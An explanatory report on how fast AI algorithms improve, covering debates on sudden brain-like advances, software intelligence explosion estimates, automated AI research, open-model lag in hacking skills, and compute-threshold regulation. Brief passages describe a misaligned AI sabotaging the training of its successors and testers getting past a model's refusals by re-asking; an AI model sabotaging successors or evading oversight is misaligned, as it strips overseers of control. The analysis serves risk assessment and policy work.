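Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the main reply in his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that someone will have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before anyone has an efficient one, and that it will first become useful on a huge cluster, where its developers can make up for its faults with computing power. He expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine early versions with language models to get useful results sooner. Those results would attract investment and give the world advance warning of the new method.

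Greenblatt gives the example of a version 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. If the brain uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP over a lifetime, this version would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, close to the largest published estimate for any model. That is $200 million at the commenter's prices, so only rich companies or governments could build it. If Byrnes is right that the first impressive version will be within a factor of ten of the final one, it would cost about $130,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

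He also doubts that a simple idea takes little time to develop. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet getting from there to current systems took years of research. Go and chess programs also took years to go from good amateur to world champion. From AlphaGo Zero's published results, Greenblatt estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects smaller returns for AI in general, at about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement would take around 40,000 times as much. A large company could easily manage a 300-fold increase over Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, but a 40,000-fold increase would exceed the largest published estimate.

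Another commenter makes a similar argument from biology. Evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful on their own, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful inventions. If there are 20, researchers might need only a few to build something that attracts attention, and then take years to find the rest. A third commenter objects that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, yet people who copy a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece.

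Byrnes accepts that the algorithm will work badly before it works well, and his claim is about what happens after it first does something language models can't. Until then, he thinks, nobody outside a small field will care, because language models will do everything useful better and more cheaply. Many research methods already have a few enthusiasts and no commercial importance, and he expects this one to look the same until shortly before superintelligence. He also thinks that mixing in imitation would hold the new method back, because a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat things it doesn't understand, while a person would ask about them.

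Byrnes's explanation of why investors might ignore the early versions is plausible, but it is less convincing if language models can use parts of the new algorithm. Byrnes thinks the parts are either useless to language models or already familiar to their developers. Greenblatt doubts this, and he can point to reasoning training, which developers added to existing models and scaled up within a year. Byrnes also compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt notes that the comparison better supports his own view, because AlphaGo came from a large company with a lot of computing power.

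### Do new methods quickly reach their limit?

Byrnes returns to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, asking whether researchers who start using a new machine learning method get close to its maximum efficiency quickly, or spend thousands of person-years finding improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. If they get there quickly, the first impressive version of a brain-like algorithm would already need almost as little computing power as the final one, leaving little time for warning.

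Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the quick version, because by his count the core learning algorithm has improved less than 10× since the transformer. He expects a brain-like algorithm to develop even faster, because it wouldn't depend on collecting training data and each experiment would need little computing power. He calls the evidence from language models weak and says it depends on a breakdown of past progress that may be wrong.

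Byrnes says he hasn't checked whether image recognition fits the pattern. It seems to fit less well, since Hernandez and Brown found that training an image classifier to AlexNet's level became 44 times as efficient in seven years. But some of that gain came from new network designs, which Byrnes might count as new methods.

Paul Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky and argued that progress would be gradual, but in 2018 he guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could almost match the best AI of 2017 within three years. This untested guess amounts to 60 person-years, which is twice Byrnes's upper figure but still tiny compared with the effort that researchers actually put in.

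Language models are a poor test of the person-years claim, because their efficiency gains measure how much less computing power it takes to do the same thing, not how much work it takes to turn a curiosity into a system that outperforms people at almost everything. Many thousands of people have been doing that work on language models since 2018, and it isn't finished. Byrnes attributes most of the work to the models' need for data and computing power, which he thinks a brain-like system would largely avoid. Greenblatt's view is closer to how the technology has developed so far. His reply gives good reason to think a jump without warning is unlikely, but it can't rule one out, because nobody has observed an algorithm of the kind Byrnes describes.

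### What this would mean for language models

If Byrnes is right, the most dangerous AI research today might involve small experiments that few people follow. We would learn little about it from testing current models. He worries that campaigns against language models could even help this research, because researchers who want to replace language models can present their work as the safer alternative.

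Language models could be dangerous without learning as efficiently as people do. A developer only has to teach a model a skill once, however inefficiently, and can then run thousands of copies. That is how models got so good at hacking. Byrnes describes an additional danger, and doubts about his argument don't make current models any safer.

Byrnes expects language models to help find the algorithm that would replace them, but only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. On his own assumptions, they may help more than that, because if training runs needed as little computing power as he thinks, an AI system could test a great many candidate algorithms.

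## Could AI systems find the advances themselves?

AI systems already do much of the engineering in AI research, and they have found many small improvements on their own. None is publicly known to have discovered an advance as large as the transformer or reasoning training. Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much computing power it takes to test them. Published estimates differ on whether it would keep accelerating or eventually slow down, but it could produce a dangerous model before slowing down.

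### How the feedback loop works

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI progress by improving AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run as many of them as its chips allow. When they find a more efficient method, the same chips can run more of these researchers, or better ones, which then look for the next method. Hardware has a similar feedback loop, but it is slower because factories take years to build.

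The first step could be large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research instead of serving customers.

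But researchers usually find the easy ideas first. Economists summarise the balance with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. When the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency rises by a factor of 2ʳ, so it doubles if *r* = 1 and quadruples if *r* = 2.

Suppose that research effort rises in step with software efficiency, so that software twice as efficient supports twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. It therefore takes

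2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the results are as follows:

| *r* | First three doublings (months) | Doublings after one year | Doublings after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| 1.9 | 4, 2.9, 2.1 | 5.6 | No finite answer |

With *r* = 1.2, the first year would look almost ordinary. Software would become 11 times as efficient, compared with 8 times at a steady pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold from a different model, warns that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, so the speed of new releases is a poor guide to whether it has started.

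The formula can't hold for long. With *r* = 1.2, it gives infinite efficiency after about three years, and with *r* = 1.9 after 14 months. *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are. Training time is also a limit, because a frontier run can last three months or more, which is longer than the fourth doubling would take with *r* = 1.2. Developers could keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this would bring.

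### Is *r* above or below 1?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the early evidence in 2025 and thought an explosion was plausible. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with earlier estimates of software progress. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the interval for one of the other fields went as low as 0.4.

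Papers are a crude measure of effort. Language researchers have borrowed important ideas from computer vision, for example, and a count of papers on language misses that work. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They estimated that compute accounted for about two thirds of the research budget, which gives

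*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So the two methods put language models on opposite sides of the threshold. The second method leaves out academic research that OpenAI used, which is similar to the first method's flaw.

Chan and colleagues used the higher, paper-based estimates for their main example. Averaged over the three fields, these imply that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

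This is faster than the formula above gives, because the averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. That fits poorly with the paper's warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate of discovery, the same *r* of about 1.4 would give a tenfold acceleration in about 23 months.

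### The cost of testing ideas

All these calculations assume that research output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. But AI researchers use most of their computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Twenty million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and running the researchers would take up some of those chips.

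Small experiments take little compute, but their results can be misleading. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small experiments can also miss ideas that work only at larger scale. For example, a small test of reasoning training on GPT-2 would probably have shown nothing useful.

Josephson and his team looked at how often this has mattered. They followed successive generations of the GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models, assuming that training data would change least within a family. They then sorted the advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal numbers in a steady range, already sped up the small networks of 2016. Multi-query attention, described earlier, became valuable only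 in large models.

Josephson thinks the compute-dependent group may account for about 99% of the total gain. That would make an explosion on fixed hardware less likely, because automated researchers could miss the most valuable ideas or be unable to confirm them. But nearly all the advances in that group were the transformer or variants of it, so the 99% mostly reflects one invention. The team ran its own tests at a single small size and relied on published work for the rest. It also left out everything after pretraining, including reasoning training.

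The estimate of *r* can account for a fixed stock of chips. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and can't grow, doubling the number of researchers multiplies total effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides *r* by three, which puts all their estimates below 1.

Anson Ho later pointed out two further problems with the usual estimates, one that makes *r* too low and one that makes it too high. The estimates are based on software improving 3× a year, but he now thinks 10× is closer. Since *r* is roughly the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort, this change would about double *r*. But the estimates also count gains from scaling, such as the transformer's growing advantage in larger runs, as the result of research. Using figures from an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought finds that software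 efficiency doubled every 7 months as training runs grew. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled only every 13 months, so almost half of the apparent pace came from larger runs.

Applying these corrections one after another to the two estimates for language models gives a rough idea of how much they matter:

| Correction, added to those above it | *r* from papers | *r* from OpenAI's compute and staff |
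|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| Compute for experiments stays fixed | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Software improves 10× a year instead of 3× | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Almost half of the gains came from larger runs | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Most of the corrected values are below 1, but they don't warrant much confidence because the last correction comes from pretraining experiments. Much of the 10× may come from data and post-training, where nobody has measured the effect of scale. After considering these problems, Ho came to think an explosion was less likely, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out.

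### Could automated researchers get around the bottleneck?

The correction for fixed compute assumes a particular trade-off between chips and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the actual trade-off using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their answer depended on how they defined an experiment. In one version of the analysis, companies could readily replace compute with more research work. They could not in the other version, which assumed that useful experiments grow along with frontier training runs. Using less compute per experiment wouldn't solve the problem in that case, because the same efficiency gains would make frontier runs effectively larger, and the experiments would have to grow too.

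Even a real bottleneck might allow a lot of acceleration before it took hold. A common formula in economics combines research labour *L* and compute *K* into total effort:

effort = (½*L*ᵖ + ½*K*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

A negative *p* means that neither input can fully replace the other. With *p* = −0.2, if the number of AI researchers grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and effort levels off at 32 (2⁵) times *K*. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar maximum speed-up, about 30 times. At that pace, a year of software progress would take about 12 days, so a limit this high offers little reassurance.

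Automated researchers could also design better experiments. Chan and colleagues note that developers already predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and more research might improve these predictions. Davidson thinks experiments near the frontier are often unnecessary. To test this, researchers could check whether AI systems working only with small runs can pick out methods that later succeed in large ones.

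Better data might get around the problem without larger training runs. AI systems could write new practice tasks, build automatic checkers for them and train the next model on the results. If most past progress came from data, as Millidge argues, automating this work could make progress much faster. It would work best where a computer can check the answers quickly, as in programming and AI research.

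The finding that the biggest advances depend on scale also implies that a bottleneck today might be followed by a stronger explosion later, after more years of building data centres. In Forethought's account, more algorithms become available to discover as compute grows, so an explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP could draw on methods that are useless at 10²⁷.

Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers expected to have more compute every year, and may for that reason have found mostly methods that work best at large scale. An AI system told to make progress on a fixed number of chips would look for methods that don't depend on scale. Nobody knows how many of those exist. If Byrnes is right about the brain, there is at least one very good one, and testing candidates would take little compute.

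### What AI systems have discovered so far

The best-known attempt to automate the search for new architectures is ASI-Arch, which Yixiu Liu and colleagues described in 2025. Language-model agents proposed a change to a network's design, wrote the code, trained a small model, analysed the result and used what they learned in the next round. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 chip-hours, the researchers reported 106 designs that beat the human-made ones they started from. All of these used linear attention, a relative of the fixed-memory designs discussed earlier, and the largest test models had only a few hundred million weights. The system can evidently search for designs without help, but given the history of the transformer, those designs may not still be better in a frontier run.

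Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, produced a gain at full scale. It made one frequently used calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the general problem with a simple formula. If training depends on two processes with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, total efficiency *A* follows

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

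If two parts of the work take equal effort and AI reduces the effort for one to zero, total output only doubles. The paper therefore predicts growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to measure and then stalls on the others.

METR saw something similar when it gave agents the NanoGPT contest in July 2026. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and extra spending on people continued to produce improvements for longer. The agент results come from a single run, so they are suggestive at best.

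Open-ended research has been harder still. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But the newest models still fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work in November.

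Developers' own figures are more impressive. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, meaning that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress.

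These findings are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude may also be leading the easier quarter of the work.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

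Choosing what to work on is the harder skill, but AI systems show signs of improving at it too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares decisions about AI research made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Here too, the models' developer ran the comparison.

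Models have an easier task in mathematics because a program can check a proof cheaply. No one can be sure that a training method works at the frontier without trying it there.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this from the available data in September 2026. In their model, progress accelerates by itself when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

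- the growth in software efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is unknown;
- the number of index points that come from a given increase in software efficiency, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase.

The unknown quantity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

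To estimate the real figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain over the same period. They concluded that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

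This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If software improves 10× a year, as Ho guesses, the first quantity rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so Anthropic's 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4× to 2×. A twofold gain is about 4% a point, which is below either threshold. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than 3× a year, each unit of it may be producing less. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

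Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among 22 authors, reach a similar judgement in their September paper. They say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. It matters that many prominent researchers take the idea seriously, but their paper isn't independent confirmation, because it cites an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' work for this claim and Eth and Davidson are among its authors.

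The paper also calls the evidence on compute mixed, and says there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit progress. There is also no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. The paper argues that governments should require companies to report this kind of information, much of which only the companies have.

Opinion has continued to shift since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. But no published measurement since September has shown whether *r* is above 1.

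### A burst could be enough

The debate about *r* is about whether progress would keep accelerating, but a serious threat might not require that. Suppose full automation immediately multiplied research effort by ten, cutting the time for the first doubling of software efficiency from 4 months to 0.4. Even with *r* = 0.7, so that each doubling took longer than the last, software would become about 290 times as efficient within a year. At the ordinary rate of 3× a year, the same gain would take about five years. If training compute also kept growing 5× a year, software and compute together would produce an equivalent gain in about two years.

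A tenfold increase in research effort is conceivable even if compute is a bottleneck. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with a few million automated ones would increase their number a thousandfold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, this would multiply total effort by 1,000^(1/3), or ten. The increase would probably be gradual because companies are automating one task after another, which would leave more time to notice it. The calculation also ignores the time it takes to train new models.

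The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up progress first on tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than on everything at once. This would help the economy less than a broad acceleration. But a computer can also check whether a hack worked, so models could become much more dangerous to computer networks while remaining mediocre at laboratory work.

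Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might also come across a method for learning efficiently after release. Herd thinks current models lack this ability, and the system would have supplied it without anyone asking. If people had largely stopped following the research by then, they might not understand what the system had found. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system in that position could also sabotage the training of its successors.

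## How quickly would an advance spread, and could rules on computing power contain it?

A company that found an important advance probably couldn't keep the resulting capability to itself for long. In 2026, models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. If an advance needs large training runs, limits on computing power could delay its spread by several years. They would do much less against an advance that works on existing models, and almost nothing against one that needs only a handful of chips. Some researchers therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well. Such restrictions would be harder to enforce and would harm science more.

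### Who gets a new capability first?

The access effect and the performance effect described by Pilz and colleagues come from the same improvement. The idea goes back to *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to methods that need less data. Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and three developers can afford 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP. Once methods become 10 times as efficient, the richest developer can reach it. The second needs a total gain of 100×, and the third needs 10,000×. By the time the second developer succeeds, the first has ten times the effective compute the capability requires, and may already have a stronger one.

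A sudden advance preserves this order only if it is smaller than the gaps between budgets. A 10× advance would give the capability to the richest developer alone, while a published 10,000× advance would give it to all three at once.

Some dangerous tools have never needed a large budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The pattern of rich developers reaching new capabilities first applies mainly to general-purpose models.

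Pilz and colleagues argue that a head start helps defenders more against hacking than against biological weapons. In computer security, a company with more chips can run more copies of a model than an attacker whose model is equally good. But a fix works only after people install it, and many small firms won't do that within four months. In biology, a very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

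### How far behind are the followers?

The lag behind leading models is easiest to measure for open-weight models. On Epoch AI's index, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months, also using outside data.

The lag could be longer for dangerous skills, so AISI measured hacking separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a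 lag of 6 to 10 months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's results were less even. It matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but it did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking. However, AISI estimated that a full-length run on the network cost only $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could afford many more attempts at that price, although repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

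V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI's testers got past these safeguards by asking again. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

Later in the summer, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a stronger open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, had averaged 16 steps. But Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading US models at writing attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, scoring 32.2% against their 76.2%. It never gained full control of the target, which the US models did in 20 of 41 cases.

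So the gap seems widest for the most advanced hacking skills, which a single figure in months can hide. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model as good at hacking would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps. The lag is also measured between public releases. A company that uses a model privately for several months before releasing it has longer to prepare defences, but everyone else gets less warning.

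### What makes copying faster or slower?

Google published the transformer, so any rival could use it. Companies are more secretive now. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and training methods in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. They think that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, when someone leaks them, or when another laboratory has the same idea. Governments and competitors may also steal a model's weights. Keeping a method secret doesn't always delay rivals for long, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly released a rival to o1-preview.

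With distillation, a follower trains its model on another model's outputs and doesn't need to know the method behind them. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain Kimi K3's uneven skills. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so the outputs would have contained few examples of them. Kimi K3's skills would look much the same if writing such attacks were just harder to learn, so they don't prove the accusation. But if the explanation is right, filters built to prevent misuse also slow the copying of dangerous skills.

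A shortage of chips holds followers back most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead there without better access to compute. Catching up is much easier below the frontier. When they included small developers, the least compute used to reach a modest exam score fell almost 8,000-fold over the roughly two and a half years their data covers. A lack of data can also hold followers back. A rival that learns a company's training recipe still lacks the expert-written problems and practice tasks the company paid for, though it may be able to recover some of their value through distillation.

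None of these obstacles matters to someone who already has the weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

An advance that improves finished models could spread almost as easily. Many groups could now take a good open-weight model and apply a method as cheap as R1's reasoning training. They would need to know the method, but they wouldn't have to do their own pretraining or own a giant data centre.

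### How long would a compute threshold last?

Existing laws use training compute as a rough sign of danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. It mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and it places more duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law forbids training a large model. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

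A fixed threshold misses more and more as methods improve. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it drops below a limit *T* after

*t* = ln(10²⁶ / *T*) / ln *g*

years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60, the range of central estimates discussed earlier:

| Limit | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
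| 10²⁴ FLOP, a proposed ban | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a year's work for 16 H100 chips | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²² FLOP, proposed monitoring | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

The third row assumes that the chips run at 40% of their full speed. At the 2025 prices used in the earlier comparison with the brain, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $67 million and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about $670,000. So in 1.1 to 4.2 years, a small company could afford a capability that only a large one could afford before. Cheaper chips would shorten that time.

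A sudden 10× gain would take 2.1 years off every figure in the first column and one year off every figure in the second. A 1,000× gain would immediately cut the requirement to 10²³ FLOP, and 16 chips could do that training in about six months. Governments could lower a threshold if they learned about the advance in time, but each reduction would cover more companies and universities whose models are harmless.

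### A cap on training and a ban on research

Scher and colleagues respond with a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it and bring in other countries. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models or doing permitted training. People could still use today's AI.

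The ban would start well below today's frontier. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a very dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

The monitoring could also catch some advances that don't need pretraining. R1's reasoning training took 147,000 chip-hours, which would have kept 16 chips busy for more than a year. To use more chips than that, DeepSeek would have needed a monitored facility. A method that needed a hundredth as much computation could escape notice, since 16 chips would finish it in about four days.

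Better algorithms would gradually make any cap on computing power less effective, so the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for this restriction. If people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, governments would need far more intrusive measures to stop them, and those measures would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking and that some would share results through underground networks. They expect a ban to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", but give no evidence for that figure.

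Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

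Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, asks in *The Closing Window* the more modest question of whether governments could still restrain AI later if they wanted to. He lists 15 developments that could stop them and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates untracked chips as difficult to recover, and better algorithms, new kinds of AI and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Even if a company deleted such a model, it might not be able to prove to a rival country that no copies remained.

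Barnett thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them, and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. He also wants them to develop ways to check what chips are doing and start sharing information with rival countries. These steps are far less burdensome than a halt and would be useful under many policies. But none of them slows algorithmic research, one of the developments he considers almost irreversible, and they would gain less time if a sudden advance came soon.

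### More computing power, slower algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, illustrates its recommendations with a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think people can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

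Under this plan, the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, while the countries tried to slow progress in algorithms. That is about 4.6× more compute each year for nine years, close to the ordinary growth assumed earlier, so any slowdown in this period would have to come mostly from algorithms. The plan is appealing because governments can see data centres and decide how fast they grow, whereas a new algorithm can appear without warning and can't be taken back.

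The plan would control research by making it open. *total research transparency would be nice* quotes the main rule: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Countries would then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps ban it. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods if they had to share them immediately. But openness would speed up the spread of any method that wasn't stopped first. If someone published a way to make existing open-weight models much more dangerous, it would be too late to discuss a ban.

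Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Both could be right, because a follower might soon reach a leader that had stopped, then slow down once it had nobody left to copy. The record of fast catch-up doesn't show how quickly a follower would advance after catching up.

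### How scale dependence changes the choice

Forethought argues that both plans misjudge algorithmic progress. If the largest past gains appeared only because training runs grew, a cap on training would also slow much of the algorithmic progress expected to undermine it. The cap would then stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of 3× progress a year implies, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

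Forethought's doubling times for software efficiency amount to gains of 3.3× a year as training runs grew, but 1.9× at a fixed scale. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ after about 4 years at the faster rate, or 7 at the slower one. At the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han found in an experiment with small training runs, the same drop would take about 10 years.

Those longer estimates are optimistic because they come from small pretraining runs and leave out reasoning training and most distillation. Forethought suspects that reasoning training also depends on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Nearly all of the fixed-scale gain came from the transformer, so the average spreads one large jump over many years. Another invention like the transformer could undo a cap on computing power much faster.

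Scher and colleagues' treaty would also let existing models keep running, so people could still distil them. Small models could then approach the strongest existing models but not surpass them. A cap would therefore be better at preventing new dangers than at containing capabilities that a closed model already has.

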